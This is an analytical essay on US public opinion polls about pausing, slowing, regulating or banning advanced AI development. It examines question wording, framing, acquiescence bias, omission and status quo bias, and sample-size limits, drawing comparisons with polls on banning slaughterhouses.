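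Even if the explanation is right, it does not imply that polls exaggerate support for slowing AI. Nearly two-thirds of these respondents had ignored AI's effects on society, and they were more favourable to AI than the rest, so reminding them of those effects might increase support for restraint.

Opinions on a general question can also differ from opinions on a particular case. For Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, 1,087 US adults answered questions aloud in March and April 2026. They leaned against using AI in war when asked about it in general, but more supported than opposed it when the question described AI processing targeting data in Iran. Most had little to say about individual AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart.

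Two polls from early 2023 suggest, but cannot prove, that the description of AI can greatly change people's answers. Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of its respondents expected it to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% equal amounts of each. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm, and 19% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's phrase may have made people imagine hostile or frightening machines.

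The polls differed in several other ways:

- Monmouth's fieldwork was in January. By April, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause had been in the news.
- Monmouth had 805 respondents and Rethink Priorities had 2,444.
- Monmouth interviewed people by telephone. Rethink Priorities recruited them from Prolific, an online pool of paid participants, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population.
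- Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm, so people with a slight leaning had less reason to choose the middle.

Sample size doesn't explain the 39-point gap, since chance differences between samples this large are only a few points. The extra answer options probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it. The middle group was 27 points smaller in the second poll, and even if all 27 points had gone to "more good", that figure would have risen from 9% to 36%, not 48%.

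Another pair of questions gives a rough idea of how much the remaining differences between the polls matter. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities both asked, in very similar words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%. Since these results differ by 15 points despite the similar wording, it would be a mistake to attribute all of the larger gap to the phrase "computers that can think for themselves".

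### The slaughterhouse polls

Animal advocates have had a similar dispute. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, which later ran the AIMS survey, asked 1,094 US adults whether they agreed with short statements such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Among those with an opinion, 47.4% agreed with that statement, 48.9% with a ban on factory farming and 32.5% with a ban on all animal farming. Including people with no opinion, the figures were 43%, 42% and 30%, respectively.

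These results were surprising because almost all Americans eat meat. They also conflicted with another answer in the same survey, in which 97% agreed that eating meat was a personal choice and that nobody had the right to tell them what to do. Two researchers, Norwood and Murray, doubted the results and repeated the question in 2018, but they also found 47% support for closing slaughterhouses. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that closing slaughterhouses would leave them unable to eat meat. Of these supporters, 27% said they had not, and excluding that group reduced support to 34%.

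Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports a different kind of test, from 2022. Respondents were told that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, and what a slaughterhouse was. They then read supporters' argument that killing animals is wrong and cannot be humane, and opponents' argument that people have a right to eat meat, that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that a ban is not needed to prevent cruelty. A random half of the 700 respondents in the first survey also had to explain their answer, as did all 2,698 in the second.

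| Survey | Form of the question | Support for banning slaughterhouses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute; Norwood and Murray (2017–2021) | Short statement | 39–43% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Arguments for and against | 20.4% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Arguments, and a request for reasons | 7.9% |
| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | Arguments, and a request for reasons | 15.7% |

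All of these figures include people who had no opinion. In the largest survey, 67.7% opposed the ban. Rethink Priorities warns that advocates who relied on the earlier numbers could run costly campaigns for measures that most people reject.

The fall from about 40% to between 8% and 20% is large, but nobody randomly assigned people to the short statement or the full question, and the samples, years and answer options also differed. The only randomised comparison was between people who were asked for reasons and people who were not. Before weighting, support was 11.5% among those asked and 16.5% among the others, but the margin of error on that 5-point difference was also about 5 points, so the effect is uncertain. The arguments may not have been evenly matched, since the opponents had several practical points and the supporters had one moral principle that few meat-eaters accept. Rethink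 Priorities acknowledges that other arguments might have produced other results.

People can also eat meat and sincerely want it banned. In Sentience Institute's *New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming* (2017), its research director, Jacy Reese Anthis, said that people could eat turkey at Thanksgiving and still want society to move away from animal farming. Votes on eggs provide some evidence for this, since many people vote to ban a product they buy. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses in the city. That is far more than 16%, but the campaign's organisers objected only to having slaughterhouses nearby.

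Defenders of the AI polls reply that the comparison exaggerates the problem. Banning slaughterhouses would take away something most respondents buy every week, whereas a pause on training new AI systems would leave today's chatbots running and change little that most people would notice. Respondents therefore have less reason to change their minds about a pause when a question spells out the consequences. They may also feel less pressure to give a virtuous answer, since most people think factory farming is bad and there is no such agreement about AI.

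There is some evidence for both points. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities told people that some technology leaders supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and that others disagreed. It found 51% in favour and 25% against, compared with 58–61% in favour across YouGov's three wordings. Support was 7 to 10 points lower, a much smaller drop than for slaughterhouses, even though Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose.

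The poll asked people to estimate how many Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average estimate was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. If people had been exaggerating their fears to make a good impression, we would expect the opposite pattern, although Rethink Priorities notes that respondents may have misjudged other people.

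However, the pause question did not mention any personal drawback, whereas the slaughterhouse question raised the right to eat meat and its price. Respondents were also much more familiar with meat than with training AI models. Overlooking personal drawbacks probably inflates support less in the case of AI, but having no prior opinion could well inflate it more.

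## Whether it matters if the measure is called a pause, a slowdown or a ban

Some pollsters and advocates draw a third conclusion from these polls, that people want AI development slowed and regulated but not halted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported from its September 2026 poll that Americans wanted to slow development "but not stop it", even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly argues, based on the institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, that most want rules for the safe deployment of AI rather than banning it outright or leaving companies unrestricted.

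If this is right, the name of the measure should matter a great deal. Polls should find large majorities for slowing or regulating AI and much less support for stopping or banning it.

Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey, which ran from February to April 2025, gives some support to the view that the public wants caution but is not hostile to AI. In it, 2,818 US adults rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, they agreed that AI poses significant danger (1.2) and slightly rejected the view that developers should accelerate AI for its benefits (−0.3). But an average close to zero can also result from strong views on both sides, and none of the statements proposed a slowdown or a halt.

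A survey for the Future of Life Institute fits the prediction less well. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of 2,000 US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until there was proof of safety. The pause was only about 10 points less popular. Respondents rated each approach separately, and many must have supported both. If the shares were 73% and 65%, for example, at least 38% of the sample supported both.

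The same survey asked about "superhuman AI", meaning systems significantly better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the adults surveyed, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and about another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Almost two-thirds therefore wanted no superhuman AI for now, but fewer than a third supported a permanent ban. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of the technology and rated arguments for and against developing it.

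### What people choose over a ban

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) survey offered respondents three approaches, two at a time (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and companies would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models. Under the "ban", it would be illegal to build systems more powerful than today's. AIPI calls these questions forced choices, although respondents could answer "not sure".

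Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. They preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of respondents therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails, even though the two questions described the ban almost identically.

Respondents can give both answers without being confused. Someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but reject it in favor of guardrails. The 42-point drop is therefore not a framing effect, because AIPI changed the alternative, not the description of the ban. Support for a ban depends on the alternative, so a poll that reports it should also report what the alternative was.

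AIPI interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That seems fair, but the wording favored the guardrails option. Respondents were told that guardrails would deal with extreme risks, such as people using AI to make bioweapons or AI "evading human control". A respondent who believed this had little reason to want a ban as well. Supporters of a pause often argue that nobody yet knows how to keep very capable systems under control, and a question that mentioned this might have produced a closer result.

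The label "outright ban" in AIPI's report is also misleading. AIPI's question described making more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. A temporary halt with a condition for ending it is a pause. Verasight called a similar measure a "pause" in 2025, and 67% supported it when there was no competing option. AIPI also presented the two approaches as mutually exclusive, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would combine them by halting advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules.

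The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, seems to have asked about a broader ban. According to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that carried a press report on the poll, Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%. That 44-point lead is almost the same as the 45 points in AIPI's survey. But when the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, 30% chose the ban and 34% unregulated development, whereas AIPI found a 46-point lead for the ban.

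The scope of the two bans could plausibly explain the difference, since a ban on AI research would stop far more than a temporary ban on systems stronger than today's. The polls also surveyed different samples at different times, and 36% chose neither side in Searchlight's question, compared with about 20% in AIPI's. Both polls found a preference for regulation over a ban, but the preference for a ban over nothing may depend on what the ban covers.

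### YouGov's three wordings

The respondents in these surveys could compare different measures, but nobody randomly assigned them to different wordings of one measure. YouGov did run a randomised test of a pause question on 7–11 April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. It divided 1,000 US adult citizens into three groups and asked all of them whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Only the introduction differed:

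- One group got the question with no introduction.
- Another first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".
- The remaining group read the same sentence about the letter, then read that critics thought it overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring enormous social and economic benefits.

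| Introduction | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Open letter | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Open letter and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have "little effect here", at least for the versions it tested. The groups were too small to justify more than a weaker claim, that there was no very large effect. With about 333 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between 57% and 61% is

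√( 0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333 ) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 7.5 points either way, so it runs from −3.5 to +11.5 points. Citing the letter might have lowered support slightly, had no effect, or raised support by as much as 11 points. Weighting would widen the interval further.

The size of a sample also determines how likely an experiment is to detect an effect that really exists, which statisticians call its power. If citing the letter truly raised support by 4 points, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in five. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance is

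n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 0.04² ≈ 2,370

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, and 0.04 to the 4-point effect. YouGov would have needed about seven times as many people in each group to have that chance of detecting a 4-point effect. With the groups it had, only an effect of about 11 points or more would have had at least an 80% chance of being detected.

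The experiment is fairly good evidence that the letter's warning and famous signatories did not create most of the support for a pause. When YouGov left them out, support was still 57%, with an interval of about 52% to 62% before weighting. The critics' argument did not noticeably reduce support, although the interval for that comparison also includes a drop of 8 points.

The share with no opinion hardly changed between the groups. If many people were forming an opinion from the introduction, we might expect that share to be lower among those who read two or three sentences about the issue than among those who read none. YouGov also found that frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. Frequent users differ from other people in many ways, but these results show no sign that familiarity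 with AI reduces support for a pause.

All three groups had just answered questions about AI as a possible cause of human extinction, so a further mention of "profound risks" may have added little to what was already on their minds. This could have made the introduction's effect look smaller than it would in a poll that began with the question about a pause.

The other limitation, which matters more for the third reading, is that YouGov varied who was quoted for and against the measure but not the measure itself. Every respondent considered the same mild pause, which would last six months and affect only "some kinds" of development. The experiment tests emphasis framing and provides no evidence about how responses would change if the word were "ban".

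### The same wording a few days apart

YouGov (2023) had already asked 20,810 US adults the open-letter version on 3 April. 69% supported the pause (41% strongly), 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure. Support was 8 points lower in the experiment's group that read the same words a few days later. That difference is twice the largest gap between wordings in the experiment.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of this. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points before weighting, nearly all of it from the smaller group. Since the wording was identical, something else must have changed the answers, and there are several candidates:

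- The first poll took place when the letter was fresher news, as YouGov points out.
- The first poll covered US adults, and the second covered adult citizens.
- The pause question was the second of only three in the first poll, after one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the second poll it followed a longer series on human extinction.

Questions about extinction would be more likely to raise support for a pause than to lower it, so question order does not obviously explain the fall. The news is a better explanation, because people had had several more days to hear objections to the letter or to forget about it. But data from two polls cannot separate these explanations.

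Polls by the same company in the same month, with the same wording, differed by 8 points. A gap of that size between polls by different companies in different years is therefore poor evidence that their different wordings caused it.

### Other polls on named measures

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral version of the question to reduce demand effects, which occur when people give the answer they think the pollster wants. Its version mentioned leaders who disagreed, and said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter instead of giving the number as more than 1,000. The researchers thought this might explain why support, at 51%, was lower than in YouGov's polls.

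The neutral answer in Rethink Priorities' poll is another possible explanation, but it cannot explain much on its own if it mainly attracted people who would otherwise have been unsure. In that poll, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. YouGov's balanced version had no neutral answer, and 20% took neither side. The share without a view for or against was therefore only 4 points higher in Rethink Priorities' poll, while support was 9 points lower and opposition 5 points higher.

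Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a survey that Verasight sponsored itself in the summer of 2025. The question described a proposal by "some experts" to temporarily pause work on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until there were stronger regulations, and did not mention any experts who disagreed. Among respondents, 67% supported the pause (36% strongly) and 16% opposed it (5% strongly).

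Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill in September 2026. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent programs, while 25% were opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independent and third-party voters and 63% among Republicans. This summary leaves out other parts of the bill, including a direction to the United States to seek international agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

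| Poll | Date and sample | Measure and who was cited | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023; 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development; letter signatories | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023; about 333 citizens | Same pause; nobody cited | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023; about 333 citizens | Same pause; letter signatories | 61% | 19% | 76% |
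| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023; about 333 citizens | Same pause; letter signatories and critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 adults | Pause on certain kinds of AI research; technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations; "some experts" in favour | 67% | 16% | 80% |
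| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | Sanders and Casar's bill: pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 73% |

The last column shows support after excluding people who were neutral or unsure, which changes the order of the polls. The Data for Progress poll has the second-highest support among all respondents but only the fifth-highest among people who took a side, because just 7% of its respondents had no view.

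Only the three rows from 7–11 April 2023 form an experiment. Verasight's 67% for a pause and Data for Progress' 68% for a pause and a permanent ban don't show whether adding the ban reduced support, because the polls were more than a year apart. If concern about AI had raised support for any restraint by 8 points in that time, and the ban had reduced it by 7, the results would be the same. One poll also covered adults and the other likely voters, and one measure was a suggestion from unnamed experts while the other was a bill from two well-known politicians.

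In every poll in the table, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. The differences between the polls strengthen this narrower claim, because no single date, sample or introduction can explain all the results. The claim also counts against the strongest form of the third reading, that people reject a halt, since most people accept a pause when a pollster asks about it alone.

That result is compatible with AIPI's finding that only 21% prefer a ban to guardrails. The questions in the table let people approve of a measure without giving up anything else, whereas AIPI made them choose. Many people evidently find a pause acceptable but think regulation is better. A politician who wants to know whether a pause would cause outrage would learn more from the questions in the table, while one with time to pass only one bill would learn more from AIPI's.

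### How to test the name alone

A pollster would have to keep the measure the same to find out whether the word "ban" reduces support. One group could read that Congress would "pause" the training of systems more powerful than today's until researchers had shown them to be safe. Other groups would read the same sentence with "suspend", "prohibit" or "ban" in place of "pause". If the sentence made the condition clear enough, all four versions would describe the same rule, and any difference in support would be close to a pure equivalence effect.

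"Slow" does not fit in that sentence, because companies that have slowed down are still training more powerful systems. More people may well support slowing AI than stopping it, but that would be a preference for one policy over another, not evidence that the wording had misled anyone.

The pollster could also vary the stated length of the measure. If half of each group read that the measure would be permanent, the results would show whether people dislike the word "ban" or the permanence they associate with it.

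Such an experiment would need about 1,500 people per word to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between any two of the four words. Four words make six comparisons, which increases the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by six would guard against this, but would raise the sample needed to about 2,300 people per word, or more than 9,000 in total.

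### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

The highest figures for restraint come from questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. In AIPI's June survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed that loss of control was a serious risk that Congress should address. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it, while 8% disagreed and 10% were not sure.

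Acquiescence could have inflated all three figures, and the way to measure it is to reverse the statement. A pollster might give half the sample "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the other half "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". Someone with a sincere opinion agrees with only one of these, but someone who agrees with everything would agree with either. If a is the share who agree with everything and u is the share who are unsure, then

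a = (agreement with the statement) + (agreement with its opposite) − 1 + u

Suppose 70% agree with the first statement, 35% agree with the second, and 10% are unsure about each. Then a is 0.70 + 0.35 − 1 + 0.10, or 15%. Subtracting that 15% from each level of agreement leaves 55% who sincerely support the regulation and 20% who sincerely oppose it. The calculation assumes that respondents read both statements correctly, but some may not, because it takes a moment to work out what it means to oppose something that slows something else down.

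AIPI did not test reversed versions of its three statements, but the level of disagreement limits how much of the agreement acquiescence could explain. On smarter-than-human AI, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. If the public were really divided equally, only 8% would have agreed sincerely, and the remaining 74 percentage points of agreement would have to come from people who agree with any statement. Even if 50% agreed sincerely, acquiescence would have to account for the other 32 points.

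The format does not guarantee a high figure either, since only half of the respondents in AIPI's earlier May survey agreed that stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be good. A more likely problem with the newer statements is that they are hard to reject. An off switch sounds sensible, and the statement about it mentions no drawbacks, alternatives or mechanism. The statement about loss of control is also double-barrelled, because it combines a factual claim with a demand on Congress.

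The survey's statement about smarter-than-human AI and its ban option would both hold back more powerful systems until someone had shown that they were safe or controllable, yet 82% agreed with the statement and 21% chose the ban over guardrails. At least 61% of respondents therefore agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban. They may have disliked making development illegal, or wanted the line drawn at human intelligence rather than at today's systems. They may also have assumed that companies would demonstrate control through guardrails.

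Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey allows a rough check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, because the same people rated opposing statements. Those who gave high ratings to "AI poses significant danger" tended to give lower ratings to accelerating AI, which suggests that they were responding to the content rather than simply agreeing.

A less reassuring result from Pulse is that people who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with a statement that put ethical problems, such as biased algorithms, ahead of more speculative harms. Rethink Priorities thinks both answers reflect a general concern about AI. That is plausible, but a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would produce the same pattern.

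Rethink Priorities also gave half of these respondents a simpler version of the ethics statement, which expressed concern about issues such as bias and privacy without comparing them to speculative harms. Its average rating was 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the version with the comparison. People were more willing to agree that these issues mattered than that they mattered more than speculative harms. Similarly, AIPI found that the ban was popular until respondents had to put it ahead of guardrails.

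Acquiescence may affect people who know little about AI more than others. In Bryson Gillette's survey, an immediate pause ranked second in support among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do. They were also one of the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%. Some of them may have supported whatever they read. But support for the two approaches could have come mostly from different people, and daily users of AI were just as likely to support unrestricted development.

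### What a moratorium would stop

"Moratorium" is more confusing than "pause" or "ban" because in American politics it can mean stopping AI companies or stopping regulation of them. In Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), reporters asked possible presidential candidates about Sanders' "pause" on the technology and, separately, about a "moratorium" on AI data centres. Common Dreams described a failed Republican attempt at a ten-year "ban" on state AI rules, followed by a bill for a temporary moratorium.

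People who oppose a "moratorium" may want to let companies build data centres or to let states restrain AI companies, depending on whether the moratorium is on data centres or on state AI laws. In AIPI's June survey, only 16% thought states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Half would let them do so until Congress passed a federal law, and another 20% would simply let them set their own rules. A headline saying that most Americans oppose an AI moratorium could accurately describe these answers, but many readers would take it to mean that Americans oppose halting AI.

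Respondents to polls on data centres may also be thinking about electricity bills or noise and not about AI at all. As in polls on AI development, though, support for a ban can depend on the alternative offered. When AIPI asked voters to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the ban was described in the same way but the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems would have to meet safety, security and transparency requirements, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

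Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* compared two replies to the argument that data centres bring jobs and help the country compete with China. A reply that called for building them while protecting consumers and the environment had a net rating of +44, compared with +4 for one that called for slowing or stopping their construction. The less popular reply also attacked "tech billionaires", and the more popular one promised that technology companies would pay their fair share, so the 40-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the word "stop".

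## What happens when the question states the cost of slowing down

Most of the questions that find majority support for a pause don't mention anything respondents would lose from one. If AI speeds up medical research, a pause would delay some treatments, and some people would die waiting for them. A pause might also slow economic growth or let Chinese companies overtake American ones. Mentioning these downsides might lower support, but psychologists have found two biases that make the size of the drop hard to predict. People seem to weigh losses differently depending on whether someone's action caused them and whether they result from changing the status quo.

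### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes a vaccination experiment that the same researchers published in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their child.

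A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set a limit well below 9. The average limit among them was about 5, so a typical one would leave the child facing a risk of 10 in 10,000 rather than accept a vaccine with a risk of 6. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) reports that participants' reluctance to vaccinate shrank sharply when they learned that the children killed by the vaccine were the same ones who would have died of flu. It grew when the deaths fell within a "risk group" and no test could show who belonged to it, even though the overall probability of death was unchanged. Choices about AI resemble the conditions in which the reluctance was strong, because the patients who would die waiting for a treatment and the people whom an AI system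 might kill would mostly be different people, and nobody can say in advance who they are.

Critics have questioned whether the vaccination studies reveal a general bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarises their objections. Some people refuse on principle to trade one risk of death against another, and balancing small probabilities is a less natural task than choosing whether to vaccinate. Many of the early experiments also showed each participant both the harmful act and the harmful omission, which may have prompted people to look for a difference.

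Jamison and colleagues therefore repeated a simpler experiment from 1991. In one of its stories, John is about to play tennis against a much stronger opponent who is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing while the opponent orders it. In the original study, 10 of 33 people thought recommending the dressing was worse than staying silent, and the other 23 saw no difference. In the repeat, 313 Americans each read only one ending, and those who read about a harmful act still rated it more immoral than the others rated the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. The results gave less support to a common explanation for omission bias, that people expect to regret actions more than inactions, because participants associated slightly more regret with having done nothing.

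*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If support for a policy depends on a normally distributed underlying attitude, and 50% are in favour, a shift of 0.45 standard deviations would raise support to 67%, and the ends of the interval correspond to 56% and 78%. The lower part of that range is more plausible for a poll about pausing AI, because the effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame. There were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

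### Attachment to the way things are

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current state of affairs. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions about matters such as jobs, investments and budgets. Each decision had a neutral version, in which all the options were new, and other versions in which one option was already in place.

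One decision was how a government commission should divide its money between research on safer cars and research on safer highways. When all four possible divisions were new, 18% of students chose to give 70% of the money to cars. When the commission was already doing so, 52% chose it. These groups were small, with 28 and 48 students, and this was one of the larger differences. Across all the decisions, the following equations summarised the results:

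share choosing an option that is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × (its share in the neutral version)

share choosing an option that would replace the status quo = 0.83 × (its share in the neutral version)

If two candidates were equally popular, for example, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations would give the incumbent a win of about 59% to 41%. They offer this as a metaphor, not an explanation of real elections. They also found that status quo bias was weaker among people with a stronger preference for one of the options, so it should matter most for a policy on which few people have firm views.

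In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the decisions online with samples of 311 and 316 Americans. They found good support for the bias in three, including the safety budget, but little in the fourth, a choice of car colour. They calculated that the original study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, so its individual figures are imprecise.

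Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car colour gave a different result because changing it costs nothing and the outcome is certain. Changing jobs or budgets can bring costs that the question does not mention. If they are right, some of what looks like bias is reasonable caution, and we should expect plenty of that caution in answers about national AI policy, because nobody can be sure what a change would do.

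They also recount a study of car insurance in two US states. In Pennsylvania, drivers had a full right to sue after an accident by default, and 75% kept it rather than accept a limited right for a lower premium. In New Jersey, the cheaper policy with a limited right was the default, and only 20% paid more for the full right. Drivers weren't randomly assigned to states, but the gap is large and they were making real choices.

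In everyday life, keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so a preference for the status quo is easy to confuse with a preference for inaction. Ritov and Baron separated the two in 1992 by telling participants that things would change unless they acted. Participants then favoured letting things change, which suggests that they were more attached to inaction than to the status quo. Schweitzer later found evidence of each bias without the other, and Baron and Ritov also found a separate preference for the status quo in their 1994 experiments.

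### Why the two biases could help or hurt a pause

A company has to build an AI system before the system can kill anyone, so deaths caused by AI look like the result of an action. Deaths from a cure that arrives late look like the result of not acting. Let A be the number of deaths that someone expects AI to cause unless development pauses, and C the number that they expect from cures delayed by a pause. Suppose they count deaths caused by an action twice, roughly as the reluctant participants in the vaccination experiment did. They will support the pause if

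2A > C

which means that they would accept a pause that cost almost twice as many lives as it saved.

The same person could also think about what Congress does, and not about what companies do. AI development continues if Congress does nothing, and a pause is an action that legislators have to justify. Deaths from delayed cures now count twice, and the person will support the pause only if

A > 2C

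For anyone who thinks C is between half of A and twice A, the answer depends on whose action they have in mind. Someone who expects AI to kill 1,000 people and a pause to kill 1,500 would support the pause in the first case and oppose it in the second, without changing either estimate.

The status quo is also ambiguous, because a pause would change what companies are doing but keep the most advanced AI as it is today. Suppose 60% of people would choose a pause over continued development in a neutral comparison. By Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, 50% would choose it if the question presented continued development as the status quo, and 67% would if the question presented today's AI systems as the status quo and more powerful ones as the change. The equations are based on students' choices about jobs and portfolios, which are weak evidence for the size of the difference, but they suggest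 that a pollster could move the result in either direction without mentioning any new fact.

One comparison fits the idea that government action needs more justification. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, since extended) includes a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters that YouGov conducted for AIPI. In that poll, 72% wanted to slow AI development and deployment, while 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. The words "legally enforced" make clear that somebody has to act. But a pause is also a stronger measure than a slowdown, which alone might explain the 23-point difference.

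### Delayed breakthroughs and slower growth

The 2025 Axios Harris poll came closest to mentioning delayed cures. In Axios's summary, 77% of respondents wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right "even if that delays breakthroughs", and the alternative was earlier breakthroughs with mistakes. Both options had a drawback, which makes this a fairer test than a question that mentions only the dangers of speed.

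The downsides were vague, however. A "breakthrough" could be a treatment for cancer or a better phone assistant, and respondents could not tell how long the delay would be or who would suffer from it. The choice also rested on the assumption that going slowly would get AI right, so respondents who doubted that had no option to choose. The 77% is therefore evidence that the bare idea of delay does not deter people, but it is little evidence of how they would view a delay that would lead to deaths.

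Verasight's January 2024 question gave an argument for each side and mentioned the broader benefits of better lives and richer economies. Slowing led by 47% to 24%, and its supporters felt more strongly. About half of them chose the most extreme point on the seven-point scale, compared with 40% of those who favored speeding up. Still, the average answer was about 4.6, only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

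A version of the question without the two arguments would show whether mentioning prosperity reduced support for slowing AI. Verasight surveyed 3,000 adults that month and bases this result on 1,000 of them, which is consistent with a split into three groups. But it reports only one version of the question and does not describe an experiment, so there is no other result to compare with the 47%.

AIPI's poll of July 2023 did include a shorter and a longer question, although reports of the results have mixed them up. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* announced that 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. According to AI Impacts, those two figures belong to different questions:

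- When voters chose between "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence", 72% wanted to slow down and 12% to go faster.
- When they had first read brief arguments, and the slower option was to go "slowly and deliberately", the split was 82% to 8%.

The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* and TIME also report 82% and 8%, so the announcement probably uses one number from each question.

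Support for slowing was 10 points higher in the version with arguments, even though we might have expected the case for speed to lower it. We can't attribute the difference to the arguments, because the answer options also changed. Only the shorter question mentioned deployment, which may have reminded people that slowing down could delay useful products.

AI Impacts also lists two Ipsos polls from April 2023 that asked about tradeoffs. In one, 75% thought the unchecked development of AI was a bigger risk, and 21% thought government regulation slowing it down was. "Unchecked" is a loaded word, and the question did not say what would be lost if regulation slowed AI. In the other poll, 43% agreed and 42% disagreed that benefits such as efficiency and productivity outweighed the potential loss of jobs. That question was not about slowing AI, but the result suggests that people can give economic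 benefits about as much weight as a familiar danger when a question names both.

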